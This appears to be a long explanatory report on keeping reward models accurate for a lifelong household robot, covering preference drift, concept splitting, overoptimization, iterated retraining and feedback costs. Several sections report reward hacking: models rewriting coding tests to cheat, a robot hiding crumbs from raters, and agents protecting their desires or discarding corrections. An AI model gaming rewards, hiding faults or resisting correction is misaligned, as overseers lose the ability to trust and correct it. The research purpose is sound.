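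*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini et al., 2026) uses the term *virtual drift* for a change that brings new inputs but leaves the right answers to the old ones unchanged. The inputs may be completely unfamiliar, like the baby, or they may be rare ones that become common. For example, the resident might start using a wheelchair when the robot has only seen one during a guest's visit. Engineers can handle virtual drift by keeping all the old comparisons and adding new ones.

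### A moving target

Each time engineers retrain the reward model on additional comparisons, the agent's objective changes. Christiano and colleagues therefore used policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and then discard the data, so every update uses fresh scores. They also gave their simulated robots a small bonus for varying their actions, because an agent that keeps repeating the same actions may never discover behavior that the new reward model scores higher.

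A lifelong agent needs to keep its experience longer. PEBBLE relabels stored experience to keep its rewards up to date, but the agent's value function will still reflect the old rewards until it has learned from the relabeled data.

In the dishwashing example, the robot had learned values of 1 for washed plates, 0.9 for a loaded machine and 0.81 for dirty plates in the sink. Suppose new comparisons reduce the reward for putting clean plates away from 1 to 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.5, only the value of washed plates changes on the first evening, to 0.6. The loaded machine drops to 0.72 on the second evening, and the sink drops to 0.73 on the third, although its correct value is now 0.16. With this simple rule, the value of the first step in a fifty-step routine would not change until the fiftieth repetition. A brain-like agent could speed this up by rehearsing the routine in its world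 model.

*Successor features* offer another shortcut. Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, describe the standard version, which splits reward and value into two parts:

reward = φ · w

value = ψ · w

Here φ lists the features of the current situation, w lists the weight given to each feature's worth, and ψ is the discounted total of each feature that the agent expects to encounter. With one feature, clean plates in the cupboard, ψ is 0.81 when the plates are in the sink. If w falls from 1 to 0.2, the value immediately becomes 0.81 × 0.2, or 0.16. The robot doesn't have to relearn what loading the machine leads to, because only the weight has changed. But ψ is based on the robot's old behavior, so it becomes outdated once the robot starts acting differently. The shortcut also requires the features to keep their meaning.

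### When one concept becomes two

The 2017 Atari reward model took raw pixels as input. The format of the pixels stays the same whatever the agent learns about the world, so the reward model can always produce a score. De Blanc (2011) points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that an agent whose goal refers only to its sensor readings never has to redefine the goal. He still finds this unsatisfactory, because sensor readings are only a proxy for what people care about and the agent may try to manipulate the readings.

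Engineers could instead attach the reward model to the internal variables of the robot's world model. The reward could then depend on what the robot believes about places the camera can't see, such as the floor behind the fridge. However, the robot keeps revising these variables as it learns. De Blanc describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, in which case its goal no longer refers to anything. He calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is an agent's model of what exists. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, uses the term *model splintering* for what happens when the concepts underlying a goal or reward function break down. His example is the ether,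 a substance physicists once believed in but later dropped from their theories.

Suppose a household robot's world model has a variable "clean", which is 1 for a clean counter and 0 for a dirty one, and the reward model gives it a weight of 1. Then the robot learns about bacteria, and "clean" becomes two variables, "looks clean" and "free of germs". In the past the robot always wiped the counter with soap and a fresh cloth, so the two variables always had the same value. The table shows the reward for three ways of cleaning under different rules for passing the old weight on to the new variables.

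| What happens to the old weight | Wipe with a dirty cloth | Disinfect but leave the crumbs | Clean properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it goes to "looks clean" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All of it goes to "free of germs" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each variable gets half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Each variable gets a full copy | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first three rules match every reward the robot has received, so we can't determine from its history which is right. The last rule gives cleaning more weight relative to the robot's other goals. If waking the resident has a reward of −1.5, cleaning the counter noisily at night used to have a total reward of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. With two full copies of the weight, the total is 2 − 1.5 = +0.5, so the robot starts cleaning at night even though nobody changed the reward on purpose.

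The same thing can happen in a neural network without any new concept, because further training can change how the network stores "clean". A reward model that still reads the old location would then be reading something else.

De Blanc tried to translate an agent's goal automatically from its old world model to a new one. In his example, the goal is to reach the right end of a corridor, which has four squares in the old model and five in the new one. A program matches the states of the two models so that each reproduces the other's predictions as closely as possible. It matched the new right end to the old right end with near certainty and split the new middle square about equally between the two old middle squares. The agent's goal is therefore still the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

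The corridor is also an easy case because the agent can see when it has reached the end. A germy counter looks just like a clean one, so a method that matches predictions would probably count it as clean. That would preserve what the robot's old variable tracked, but the resident may have cared about her health all along.

*Reward splintering for AI design* suggests that an AI could extend old definitions by following people's preferences about how to extend them, such as a preference for consistency, simplicity or caution. It would check with people at first and later continue without them. If several extensions still seemed reasonable, it would use a conservative mix of them. In the kitchen, that could mean giving the full reward only when the counter looks clean and is free of germs. A conservative mix works well when one plan satisfies every interpretation, but it helps less when the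 interpretations conflict.

Engineers could also collect new comparisons after the split, but raters could say which kind of clean they prefer only if they knew which counter had germs. A reward model that reads pixels avoids the crisis, but it also depends on what its raters know. If they see only the video, it will keep scoring the dirty cloth as highly as the fresh one.

### Finding a human concept in the robot's world model

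The example assumed that engineers could find a variable called "clean", but a learned world model has no such labels. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), Byrnes outlines a plan to find the concept of human flourishing in a brain-like AGI and edit its value function so that the concept becomes a very strong desire. He considers how anyone would know that they had found this concept and not the concept of a person saying the words "human flourishing".

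Suppose people label thousands of videos second by second for flourishing, and engineers look for internal activity that matches the labels. Smiles and cheerful music would often appear alongside flourishing, so activity that represents smiling could match the labels nearly as well. Adding videos of miserable people smiling would rule out that mistake, but engineers would have to think of each confusion in advance, as with the coin in CoinRun.

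Byrnes thinks the AGI wouldn't deliberately redefine flourishing to make it easier to achieve, because it would judge the idea by its current values. But a concept can also change without any such intent, as the kitchen robot's concept of "clean" did when the robot learned something true.

Byrnes has since become more pessimistic about the plan. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he argues that an AGI has to keep updating its beliefs to be useful, but that engineers could stop updating its desires once they seem good. Continuing to update the desires makes specification gaming worse, while stopping leaves the AGI to work out for itself what its old desires mean in terms of its new concepts. He has no solution to this dilemma.

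Using a reward model for a lifelong learner means choosing to keep updating it. When the robot's concept of "clean" splits into two, the robot can learn from further rewards which kind matters, as long as the judges can tell them apart. An innate face detector takes its input directly from the senses and works the same way however much the cortex learns. On Byrnes's account, it keeps supplying training signals to the thought assessors, which respond to new concepts.

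### When people change their minds

Cossu and colleagues use *real drift* to mean a change in the right answer to an old question. If the resident used to like strong coffee and now prefers it weak, training on the old comparisons makes the reward model less accurate.

In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) tested how agents cope with such changes. Their agents did household and office tasks, such as fetching someone's favorite drink, for 40 users simulated by a language model. The agents kept written notes on what each user liked. After a first round of learning and testing, the researchers changed the users' preferences, let the agents practice again and retested them.

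One agent could ask questions before acting but got no feedback afterward on whether it had acted correctly. Its success rate fell from 54.1 percent before the change to 35.7 percent after it, below the 44.8 percent of an agent with no memory. It had stopped asking questions because its notes seemed to answer them all. Agents that users corrected after mistakes reached about 68 percent, whether or not they also asked questions beforehand. Outdated notes did less harm in an online shopping test, where the agent that only asked questions scored 56.0 percent after the change, compared with 27.0 percent for the agent without memory.

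These agents used notes instead of a reward model, but a system that chooses its questions by a reward model's uncertainty could have the same problem. If engineers train three networks on years of comparisons in favor of strong coffee, all three will predict with confidence that the resident prefers it, and the system won't ask. Choosing questions at random wouldn't necessarily help either, because a robot that always makes strong coffee produces no clips of weak coffee to compare.

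Liang and colleagues also prove that an agent that can't learn from its mistakes may keep making them for as long as it works, while one that corrects itself after the first error makes at most about one mistake per change of preference. The proof assumes that the agent has no other reason to be unsure and that the feedback reveals the right action. A resident who dislikes her coffee will probably say so, but she can't complain about a mistake she doesn't notice.

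People's standards can shift within a few minutes. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), Ji and Chen analyzed ratings from 50 people who had watched agents learn three video games for five or ten minutes each, rating them continuously from −1 to 1. The same person often gave very different ratings to nearly identical behavior at different times. Ji and Chen think that people reward an agent for exploring at first but later expect it to make progress. Inattention could also explain some of the variation, and the analysis doesn't clearly separate it from changing standards.

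Their remedy is to turn the ratings into comparisons between moments close together in time. Ten consecutive ratings, covering five seconds, give 45 pairs, and ratings that differ by less than 5 percent of the scale count as ties. For example, an evaluator might rate two moves 0.6 and 0.4 early on, and the same two moves −0.2 and −0.4 eight minutes later. Both ratings have dropped by 0.8, but the first move is rated higher both times.

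A reward model trained on these pairs then replaced the person and guided the agent for another 15 minutes in a bowling game and 50 minutes in the other two. With the 15 evaluators who scored highest on cognitive tests, this worked better than a model trained to predict the raw ratings. With all 50, it did slightly worse in one game, where the agent searches for treasure. Ji and Chen then trained one reward model per evaluator and had the models vote on each pair. Voting gave the best results overall, and in the two harder games it beat a reward written by experts.

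Pref-GUIDE is encouraging because its reward models remained useful for several times as long as people had been giving feedback. But 50 minutes is a short time, and the game's rules were fixed. Five-second comparisons also cancel out a change in standards instead of following it. This is right when people merely become stricter, but if the resident changes her mind about coffee, the robot needs to learn about the change. Voting is also limited in a home, because the robot can't learn what this resident wants from the preferences of 49 other people.

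### Verdicts that change when preferences don't

A reward model may also reverse its ranking of two answers when nobody's preferences have changed. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) demonstrates this with four reward models for language models. The experimenters took pairs of answers that a reward model had ranked correctly, found the words that most affected its scores, and had GPT-4o replace them with words of similar meaning until the ranking flipped. In other tests, they added a sentence to the worse answer calling it helpful and safe, and a warning to the better one.

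The experimenters then trained a small correction to the scores, using features they had extracted from each reward model's internal activity. The correction restored the right ranking for 81 to 100 percent of the pairs with added sentences. It did so for 21 to 82 percent of the reworded pairs, depending on the model and the type of question.

The experimenters searched for wordings that would cause a flip, so these tests don't show how often ordinary rewording would cause one. But an agent that maximizes the score is also searching, and might find such flips by itself. Harmless changes would also build up over thirty years. The resident might repaint the kitchen, buy differently shaped plates or start using new slang. If the scores then changed, engineers would have to find out whether her preferences had changed or only her surroundings or speech.

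### Networks that stop learning or forget

All of this assumes that the networks can still learn when new labels arrive. *Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot while the friction of the ground kept changing. With a standard policy-gradient method, the robot adjusted its gait at first but gradually became worse at adjusting, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. According to *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025), reinforcement learners are especially prone to it because their own changing behavior changes the data they learn from, even when the environment stays the same.

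Dohare's team found that the ant-like robot kept adapting if they penalized large weights and used continual backpropagation, which resets neurons that contribute little. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) reports that networks that can still learn also tend to have smaller weights and fewer "dead" neurons. These are correlations, and *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause as unknown. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) finds that the amount of randomness in an agent's actions has a significant effect, but also reports that nobody has clearly identified the causal mechanisms.

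Networks can also forget old things as they learn new ones. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars on four parking tasks, one after another, which differed only in the angle of the parking spaces. A policy-gradient agent and an agent with a world model both lost most of their skill at perpendicular parking soon after moving on to diagonal parking. An agent that learned from stored experience kept the skill until new data began to replace the old data in its memory. When the researchers mixed the four tasks, all three agents learned them about as well as they had learned each task separately, so the networks were large enough to hold all four skills.

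Nolle and colleagues also tried protecting the network weights that had mattered most for earlier tasks. On a scale where zero means no forgetting, this improved the policy-gradient agent's score only from −0.90 to −0.76. Protection worked better for Chua and colleagues, who gradually changed the weight of simulated robots and the slipperiness of a floor. In their tests, methods that preserve old learning beat methods that reset parts of the network. Their best agent stored successor features that changed at different speeds.

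A home changes gradually as its resident ages, but it can also change in a day if she moves to a new apartment. It would be hard to choose one setting between preserving and resetting that suits both kinds of change.

None of these continual-learning experiments used a reward model trained on human comparisons. Such a model would probably have less trouble than the agent. The comparisons take up much less space than everything the robot has seen, so engineers can store them all. Whenever the reward model becomes slow to learn, they can train a new one on the full set, which also prevents it from forgetting what it learned from earlier comparisons.

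Fitting a reward model to all the comparisons collected so far works for virtual drift but not for real drift. Suppose the collection contains 900 comparisons from four years ago that favor strong coffee and 100 recent ones that favor weak. A reward model that fits them all will predict only a 10 percent chance that the resident prefers weak coffee. If engineers halved the weight of each comparison every year, the 900 would now count as about 56, and the prediction for weak coffee would rise to 64 percent. But a comparison from the first year about how to handle a gas leak would have almost no weight by the thirtieth, even though the right answer had never changed. To find out which old answers still hold, engineers would have to ask people some of the old questions again.

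Engineers can't replace the robot's network so easily, because it holds thirty years of skills and knowledge. An accurate reward model would help little if the robot had become slow to learn from it. Engineers could reset part of the network, as Dohare's team did, but a large reset might leave the robot behaving like a beginner again. McKinney's experiments suggest that a reward model trained mostly on skilled behavior could then fail to teach the robot.

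## What a lifetime of optimization does to an imperfect reward model

Even if engineers retrained a reward model whenever the home changed, it would still contain errors, and an agent that keeps raising its score is likely to find them. OpenAI researchers trained a language model to summarize online posts, including one by a 28-year-old who wondered whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. The model summarized the post well after moderate training against a reward model, but after much more training it wrote that a "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

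Overoptimization occurs when raising a reward model's score stops improving true performance or makes it worse. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Measuring the rise and fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the point at which further optimization against a reward model starts to make performance worse. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (a network's adjustable numbers) instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model, always picking the one it scored higher. The team trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimized the language model against them, and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

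They optimized in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score, set to zero at the start, followed these curves:

Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

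Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α reflects how fast true quality improves with distance, and β reflects how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the best-of-n score is 0.9 at d = 1, peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, and falls back to zero by d = 10.

Best-of-n sampling rarely gets that far, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. The team's largest test, with 60,000 answers, reached a d of about 3.2. Reaching 5 would take about 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning can go much further, because each update starts from the previous one. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, its curve peaks at about 1.4 when d is 2.7 and returns to zero when d is 7.4. For any values of α and β, this curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times the d at which it peaks.

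Gao and his coauthors chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage from overoptimization. A larger language model didn't overoptimize more, which is mildly good news for an agent that keeps growing, but the team compared only two sizes.

Random noise in the reward model explains part of the shortfall. Suppose its score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. On average, half of any gain in the score is then noise. Such noise slows improvement but can't reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the reversal to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping.

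### What changes for a lifelong agent

Gao's language models had learned from human demonstrations before the optimization began, so stopping early left a usable model. A household robot that learns from scratch has no sensible starting policy to stay close to, and nothing marks the point where it should stop optimizing.

A penalty on KL divergence wouldn't provide a stopping point. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had about the same effect on true performance as stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

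Without the penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If the robot followed the same pattern with a frozen reward model, and its true performance peaked after one year, that performance would fall back to its starting level during the third year. A thirty-year life is far outside the range of the experiments, and the robot's behavior might settle down instead of moving steadily away from where it began.

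Distance from the old policy is also an imperfect measure of overoptimization. A robot that learns a hundred new recipes moves far from its old policy without necessarily exploiting the reward model, while a small change that exploits an error in the model can do a lot of harm. Gao and colleagues similarly warn against using KL divergence to compare optimization methods.

Their experiments make the problem look easier than it would be in a home. The gold model's labels always matched the goal, but a resident may prefer a floor that only looks clean. Their language models also couldn't deliberately manipulate the reward model, and the team expects that the curves may break down for models that can.

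### Why true reward turns around

Overoptimization is common but far from universal. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained agents on slightly wrong reward functions in thousands of small simulated worlds. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, true reward rose and then fell as optimization continued.

Their explanation is geometric. Suppose the robot has four hours a day to divide between cooking and tidying. An hour of cooking is worth 2 to the resident and an hour of tidying 3, but the reward model swaps the two values. The robot starts idle, so more of either activity increases both the model's score and the true reward. If the robot follows the steepest increase in the score, it adds three minutes of cooking for every two of tidying until it fills the four hours with 2.4 hours of cooking and 1.6 of tidying. The true reward has risen from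 0 to 9.6.

The robot can still raise its score by replacing tidying with cooking. By the time it cooks for all four hours, its score has risen from 10.4 to 12, but the true reward has dropped to 8. The true reward starts to fall only when the robot has run out of time and has to give up one good thing to get more of another.

Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The possible policies form a shape with flat sides, and each reward function defines a direction in which its score increases. Optimization moves the policy in that direction until it reaches a side, then along that side to keep raising the score, which may take it further from what people want.

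They prove that an agent can avoid the fall by stopping when

(increase in score) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the reward vector)

where θ is the largest angle there could be between the reward model's direction and the true one. In the robot's case the angle is about 23 degrees, which puts the threshold at 1.4. Replacing tidying with cooking gains only 0.7 per unit of distance, so the robot stops at 9.6. If the engineers wrongly believed that the angle was at most 10 degrees, the threshold would be 0.6. The robot would then carry on until it did nothing but cook.

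The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but the agents stopped too soon and lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The proof also assumes a finite number of situations and actions and a correct limit on the angle. For a lifelong agent, it is more promising to use the stopping point as the time to collect more information about the true reward, and then continue with a better reward model. The team suggests this but mostly leaves it to future work.

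Testing the reward model on more clips may not give engineers a reliable limit. Suppose one clip in 10,000 shows the robot balancing dirty plates in a tower, and the reward model overrates that clip by 10 points but scores the rest perfectly. Its average error is only 0.001, yet a robot that maximizes the score may build a tower every evening. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. A low enough average error guarantees good behavior, but how low it must be depends on the data. For any fixed error above zero, there is some training data on which a reward model can meet that standard and still train a bad policy.

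*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that limiting the KL divergence can also fail if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the starting policy produces an error above t with probability 1/t². An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a million actions. If training makes such errors happen once in a thousand actions, the average score rises by about 1 or more, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006. Getting the same gain from errors above a million requires a KL divergence of only about 0.00001. A policy can therefore reach any average score within any KL limit, however small, without doing anything more useful than before.

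If the errors are light-tailed, like those of a bell curve, and independent of true quality, relaxing the KL penalty can raise true quality as far as one likes, provided that quality has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models for language and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, but they doubt that real errors are independent of quality. Engineers could also rule out extreme scores by capping the reward. A cap would stop one plate tower from outweighing a year of good work, but the robot could still build a tower every evening if each one earned the maximum.

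### Why DeepSeek avoided neural reward models

The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided neural reward models when it trained R1-Zero on mathematics, coding and logic, partly because of reward hacking at large scale. An early version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also cited the extra computing needed to retrain them. R1-Zero instead got its reward from fixed rules, which checked whether the answer was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning in the required format.

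*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, reports that rule-based rewards became prominent after this success. But it cites a finding that random or incorrect rewards can work as well as correct ones for some language models, including one specialized in mathematics. Part of the improvement in such models must come from abilities they already had, so the success of rule-based training isn't entirely due to better rewards.

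In the last stage of training the full R1 model, DeepSeek still added learned rewards, from neural preference models for helpfulness and safety (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024). According to the survey, this was feasible only because earlier stages had already established the model's reasoning skills. DeepSeek thus kept learned rewards for qualities that rules couldn't check. The household robot would need learned rewards for most of its work, because no simple rule can check whether a dinner was pleasant.

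Fixed rules don't end reward hacking either. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), language models earned their reward by passing coding tests that they could rewrite. They first tried to cheat and failed, then went back to solving the problems, and later learned to cheat successfully. Engineers who checked the models only in the middle phase might have concluded that reward hacking was no longer a problem.

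Learned rewards have continued to fail when engineers freeze them. *CoRe* (2026) describes a video generator that, within a few hundred training updates, was producing videos that all got high scores from its reward model, whether or not they were good. The paper proposes continuing to update the reward model as the generator changes.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), another survey, acknowledges that updating the reward model and policy together reduces the problem, but warns that they can adapt to each other so closely that both settle on the same shortcut. Preventing this requires an outside source of truth. For a home robot, that would mean fresh judgments from people who can see what it has actually done.

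### Retraining again and again

Gao's formula predicts a large benefit from retraining. Suppose engineers train a new reward model k times, at equal distances along the way. The gold score becomes

d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α at 1 and β at 0.5, the gold score under a single reward model falls back to zero at a distance of d = 7.4. If engineers instead use four reward models in succession, each for a quarter of that distance, the gold score at the end is 5.1. Under the formula, the gold score could rise for the agent's whole life if engineers retrained the reward model often enough to keep the distance between updates short.

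The formula assumes that α and β never change and that the distances add up. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated retraining with a small language model and a gold reward model in place of people. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences between the current model's answers, trained a new reward model and optimized the policy against it for 6,000 steps.

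Keeping all the old comparisons and returning the policy to its original state at the start of every round worked best. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score shrank, but most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

The results were much worse when each round continued from the previous round's policy. That policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. In the third and fourth rounds, its average gold score didn't rise above zero, even with a new reward model. According to the team, long optimization had made the policy's answers less varied, which left little to learn from. Moving the policy partway back toward its earlier state helped on average but didn't rescue the worst runs.

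Resetting a lifelong robot to its original state would erase everything it has learned. Engineers could keep backups and restore last month's version, but only if they noticed a problem before it affected the backups too.

Wolf and colleagues left each reward model unchanged for thousands of updates, long enough for serious overoptimization. The Atari systems instead updated their reward models throughout training, and Ibarz's team saw no lasting exploitation while labeling continued. These results suggest that engineers should correct a lifelong agent early and often, because a better reward model may not repair a policy that has already gone wrong.

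### What caution costs

Engineers can also train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a sign of danger. The robot could maximize their average score or, more cautiously, their lowest score. This table shows invented scores for four ways of cleaning up after dinner.

| Plan | Three reward models' scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash the plates as usual | 5, 5, 4 | 4.7 | 4 |
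| Balance the dirty plates in a tower | 13, 3, 1 | 5.7 | 1 |
| Use a new washing method that works better | 9, 8, 2 | 6.3 | 2 |
| Wash the plates and sweep the crumbs behind the fridge | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 |

The tower gets a higher average score than ordinary washing because one network scores it far too high. Ranking by the lowest score fixes this, but it also puts the better washing method below the ordinary one, because one network gives the unfamiliar method a low score. The lowest score also favors hiding the crumbs, because all three networks were trained on the preferences of people who couldn't see behind the fridge, so they all make the same error.

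Disagreement between networks is useful only when they make different mistakes, and experiments with combining networks have given mixed results. Averaging five networks protected new agents in McKinney's two-room world. In Wolf's experiments, averaging the reward models from successive rounds did not significantly improve on using only the latest one. Averaging the scores and using the lowest score both worked much better with larger reward models, and by the fourth round both came close to the results from training one reward model on all the data.

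Byrnes's objection that a penalty for unfamiliar behavior would block new ideas applies to this kind of caution too. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he adds that an AGI limited to familiar strategies couldn't compete with out-of-control AGIs without that limit.

This objection is much stronger for an AGI doing original research than for a robot washing plates, which can be useful for years without inventing anything. Even so, caution can sacrifice considerable reward in a simple world, as it did when Karwowski's agents stopped early. A lifelong agent could reduce this loss by asking people about promising new plans and adding their answers to the training data. Its range of permitted behavior would then grow only as fast as people could judge new plans.

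### Keep updating or stop?

These methods mostly restrict what an agent does, whereas Byrnes focuses more on what it wants. A brain-like agent has one learning process for its beliefs and another for its desires. For example, a person can learn that Kampala is the capital of Uganda without wanting anything new, but if they try a new hobby and enjoy it, they will want to do it again.

Byrnes's dilemma concerns only the agent's desires. If engineers keep updating the desires, the desires come to fit the reward function's errors, and if engineers stop, the old desires may not suit concepts the agent learns later. Which desires remain may also depend on the order of the agent's experiences or on chance.

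Stopping training early is a standard way to keep a network from learning the noise in its data. It works when the network learns the true pattern before the noise. Byrnes doubts that an agent's desires develop in this order. He expects the agent to learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because getting caught has an immediate, visible effect on how people react. If he is right, stopping early cannot give the agent the second desire without the first.

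The agent itself may also prevent updates, as people do when they refuse to try an addictive drug. Suppose taking the drug would give a reward of +10, but a person who has seen what addiction does gives the plan a value of −5. As Byrnes points out in *Reward Function Design*, the person acts on the value function and refuses the drug, so they never receive the reward that would change that value.

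For an engineer, this could be good or bad. A robot that cares about the resident's plates might realize that building towers would earn high scores and avoid trying it, for the same reason that people avoid the drug. Its good values would then protect it from an error in the reward model. But a robot that had come to like hiding crumbs could avoid situations where people would correct it.

Byrnes expects a capable agent with long-term goals to protect its desires from change by default. He imagines a man who has spent years on a nuclear disarmament project and is offered a meditation course that would make him content with the world as it is. The man would refuse because he wants the project to succeed. Byrnes doesn't think this is inevitable, since people are often happy to see their desires change as they get older.

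There may not be a safe middle course either, because, as a commenter on his post pointed out, an agent can have both problems at once. For example, the robot might have learned to exploit the raters' blind spots in the kitchen while its ideas about caring for a baby were still badly formed.

### Reward as a teacher or a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI researcher Alex Turner disputes the idea that agents trained with reward will end up wanting reward. He argues that reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. If a robot gets a reward for putting trash in a can, it becomes more likely to notice trash and pick it up. Thoughts about reward become stronger only if the robot was already having them and acting on them.

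Turner compares this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but didn't make that their main goal. Some theorems show that a learning algorithm will eventually find the highest-reward policy, but they assume that the agent keeps exploring everything. Real agents don't try every action, and would soon die if they did. Under the theorems' assumption, anyone would eventually travel across the world to take cocaine if the reward were high enough.

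He also expects an intelligent trash-collecting robot to leave its own reward button alone. The robot would understand that pressing the button would train it to care about the button, and that it would then pick up less trash. This resembles Byrnes's drug example, and both writers conclude that an agent's current values can keep it away from a high reward.

Turner later limited the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from reward without using a world model to plan. His argument therefore applies less directly to a brain-like agent, which does plan with a world model. Language models have also learned about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Partly for this reason, Turner now considers it more likely than he did in 2022 that models will pursue reward for its own sake. The experiments on o3, in which later checkpoints increasingly followed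 the grader's preferences, give his new view some support, although following a grader isn't the same as valuing reward above everything else.

Even if Turner is right, overoptimization remains a problem. Training strengthened whatever produced a high score in Gao's language models, which didn't require the models to have a high score as a goal. The robot could likewise build its first plate tower by accident, get a high score and build another the next evening. Turner's argument makes it less likely that the robot would deliberately search for the reward model's errors, but it could still come across them by accident over thirty years.

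An agent could guard against such accidents by checking an experience before learning from it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents an agent that does this. When a reward differs from what the agent expected, it makes two temporary copies of itself and trains only one on the new experience. It then uses its current reward model and value function to score how each copy would behave. The agent learns from the experience only if the trained copy scores at least as high as the other.

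In one test, the agent's task was to push a box upward, but it could collect a false bonus of 5 by repeatedly moving the box down. The ordinary agent learned to collect the bonus. The agent with the check predicted that learning from the bonus would lead to behavior it currently rated worse, so it discarded the experience.

Across four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, agents with the check did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Agents that had stopped learning before the main test did much worse on the robot tasks. Selective updating avoided both sides of Byrnes's dilemma in these small worlds. But the agents needed early experience free of reward hacking, and in most tests they could use the true simulation to predict what each copy would do. Opryshko and colleagues prove that the check rejects seriously harmful updates only if the agent's estimates of true reward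 are accurate enough.

A household robot couldn't rely on any of this. If it had already learned to hide crumbs when the checks began, it would approve of hiding more, based on its current values. The check could also block useful corrections, because the robot would judge them by those same values. Suppose it had learned to value salty dinners, and the resident gave one a low rating on her doctor's advice. The robot would discard the rating and keep adding salt.

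## How much human feedback a lifelong agent would need

Most remedies for an inaccurate reward model need people to keep answering questions. No published study has measured how many answers a lifelong agent would need. Any estimate has to extrapolate from short experiments or from theorems about simpler problems, so it depends heavily on its assumptions.

### A lifetime at the Atari rate

In the 2017 Atari runs from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, people answered 5,500 comparisons while an agent played for 50 million steps. That is one comparison per 9,091 steps, or about one every ten minutes of play at 15 steps a second.

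Suppose an agent is active for 16 hours a day for twenty years, roughly the time a person takes to grow up. At the same speed, it takes

20 × 365.25 × 16 × 3,600 × 15 ≈ 6.3 billion steps

If the agent needs comparisons at the Atari rate, people have to make about 690,000 of them. At four seconds each, the middle of the Atari raters' range, this takes about 770 hours, or six minutes a day. It would cost about $5,600 at the US minimum wage, which the Atari team used for its own cost estimate. The household robot's thirty years would raise the number of comparisons, the hours and the cost by half.

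However, the Atari rate partly depends on how long the team chose to train, so it isn't fixed by the method. The Enduro agent that learned to stay level with other cars took 1,300 comparisons in only 4 million steps. At that rate, twenty years would require about 2 million comparisons.

### A declining rate

The Atari team didn't ask questions at a steady pace. It collected 500 comparisons from an untrained agent's play, and after T steps of training it asked at a rate roughly proportional to

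5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000)

Adding up this rate over time gives a logarithm. If we scale it so that a run of 50 million steps gets 5,500 comparisons, the total after T steps is

500 + 2,085 × ln(1 + T / 5,000,000)

Over 6.3 billion steps, the agent would need about 15,400 comparisons, or 17 hours of judging. More than a third of these would come in the first two months, and in the twentieth year the agent would need only about two a week. Extending its life to forty years would add fewer than 1,500 comparisons.

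Both estimates assume that the agent spends its life on one task with fixed rules. A household robot would keep getting new tasks, and each would bring mistakes that nobody had labeled. A crude correction is to restart the declining schedule with every new task, as if nothing carried over from the old ones.

| Assumption about twenty years | Comparisons | Hours at four seconds each |
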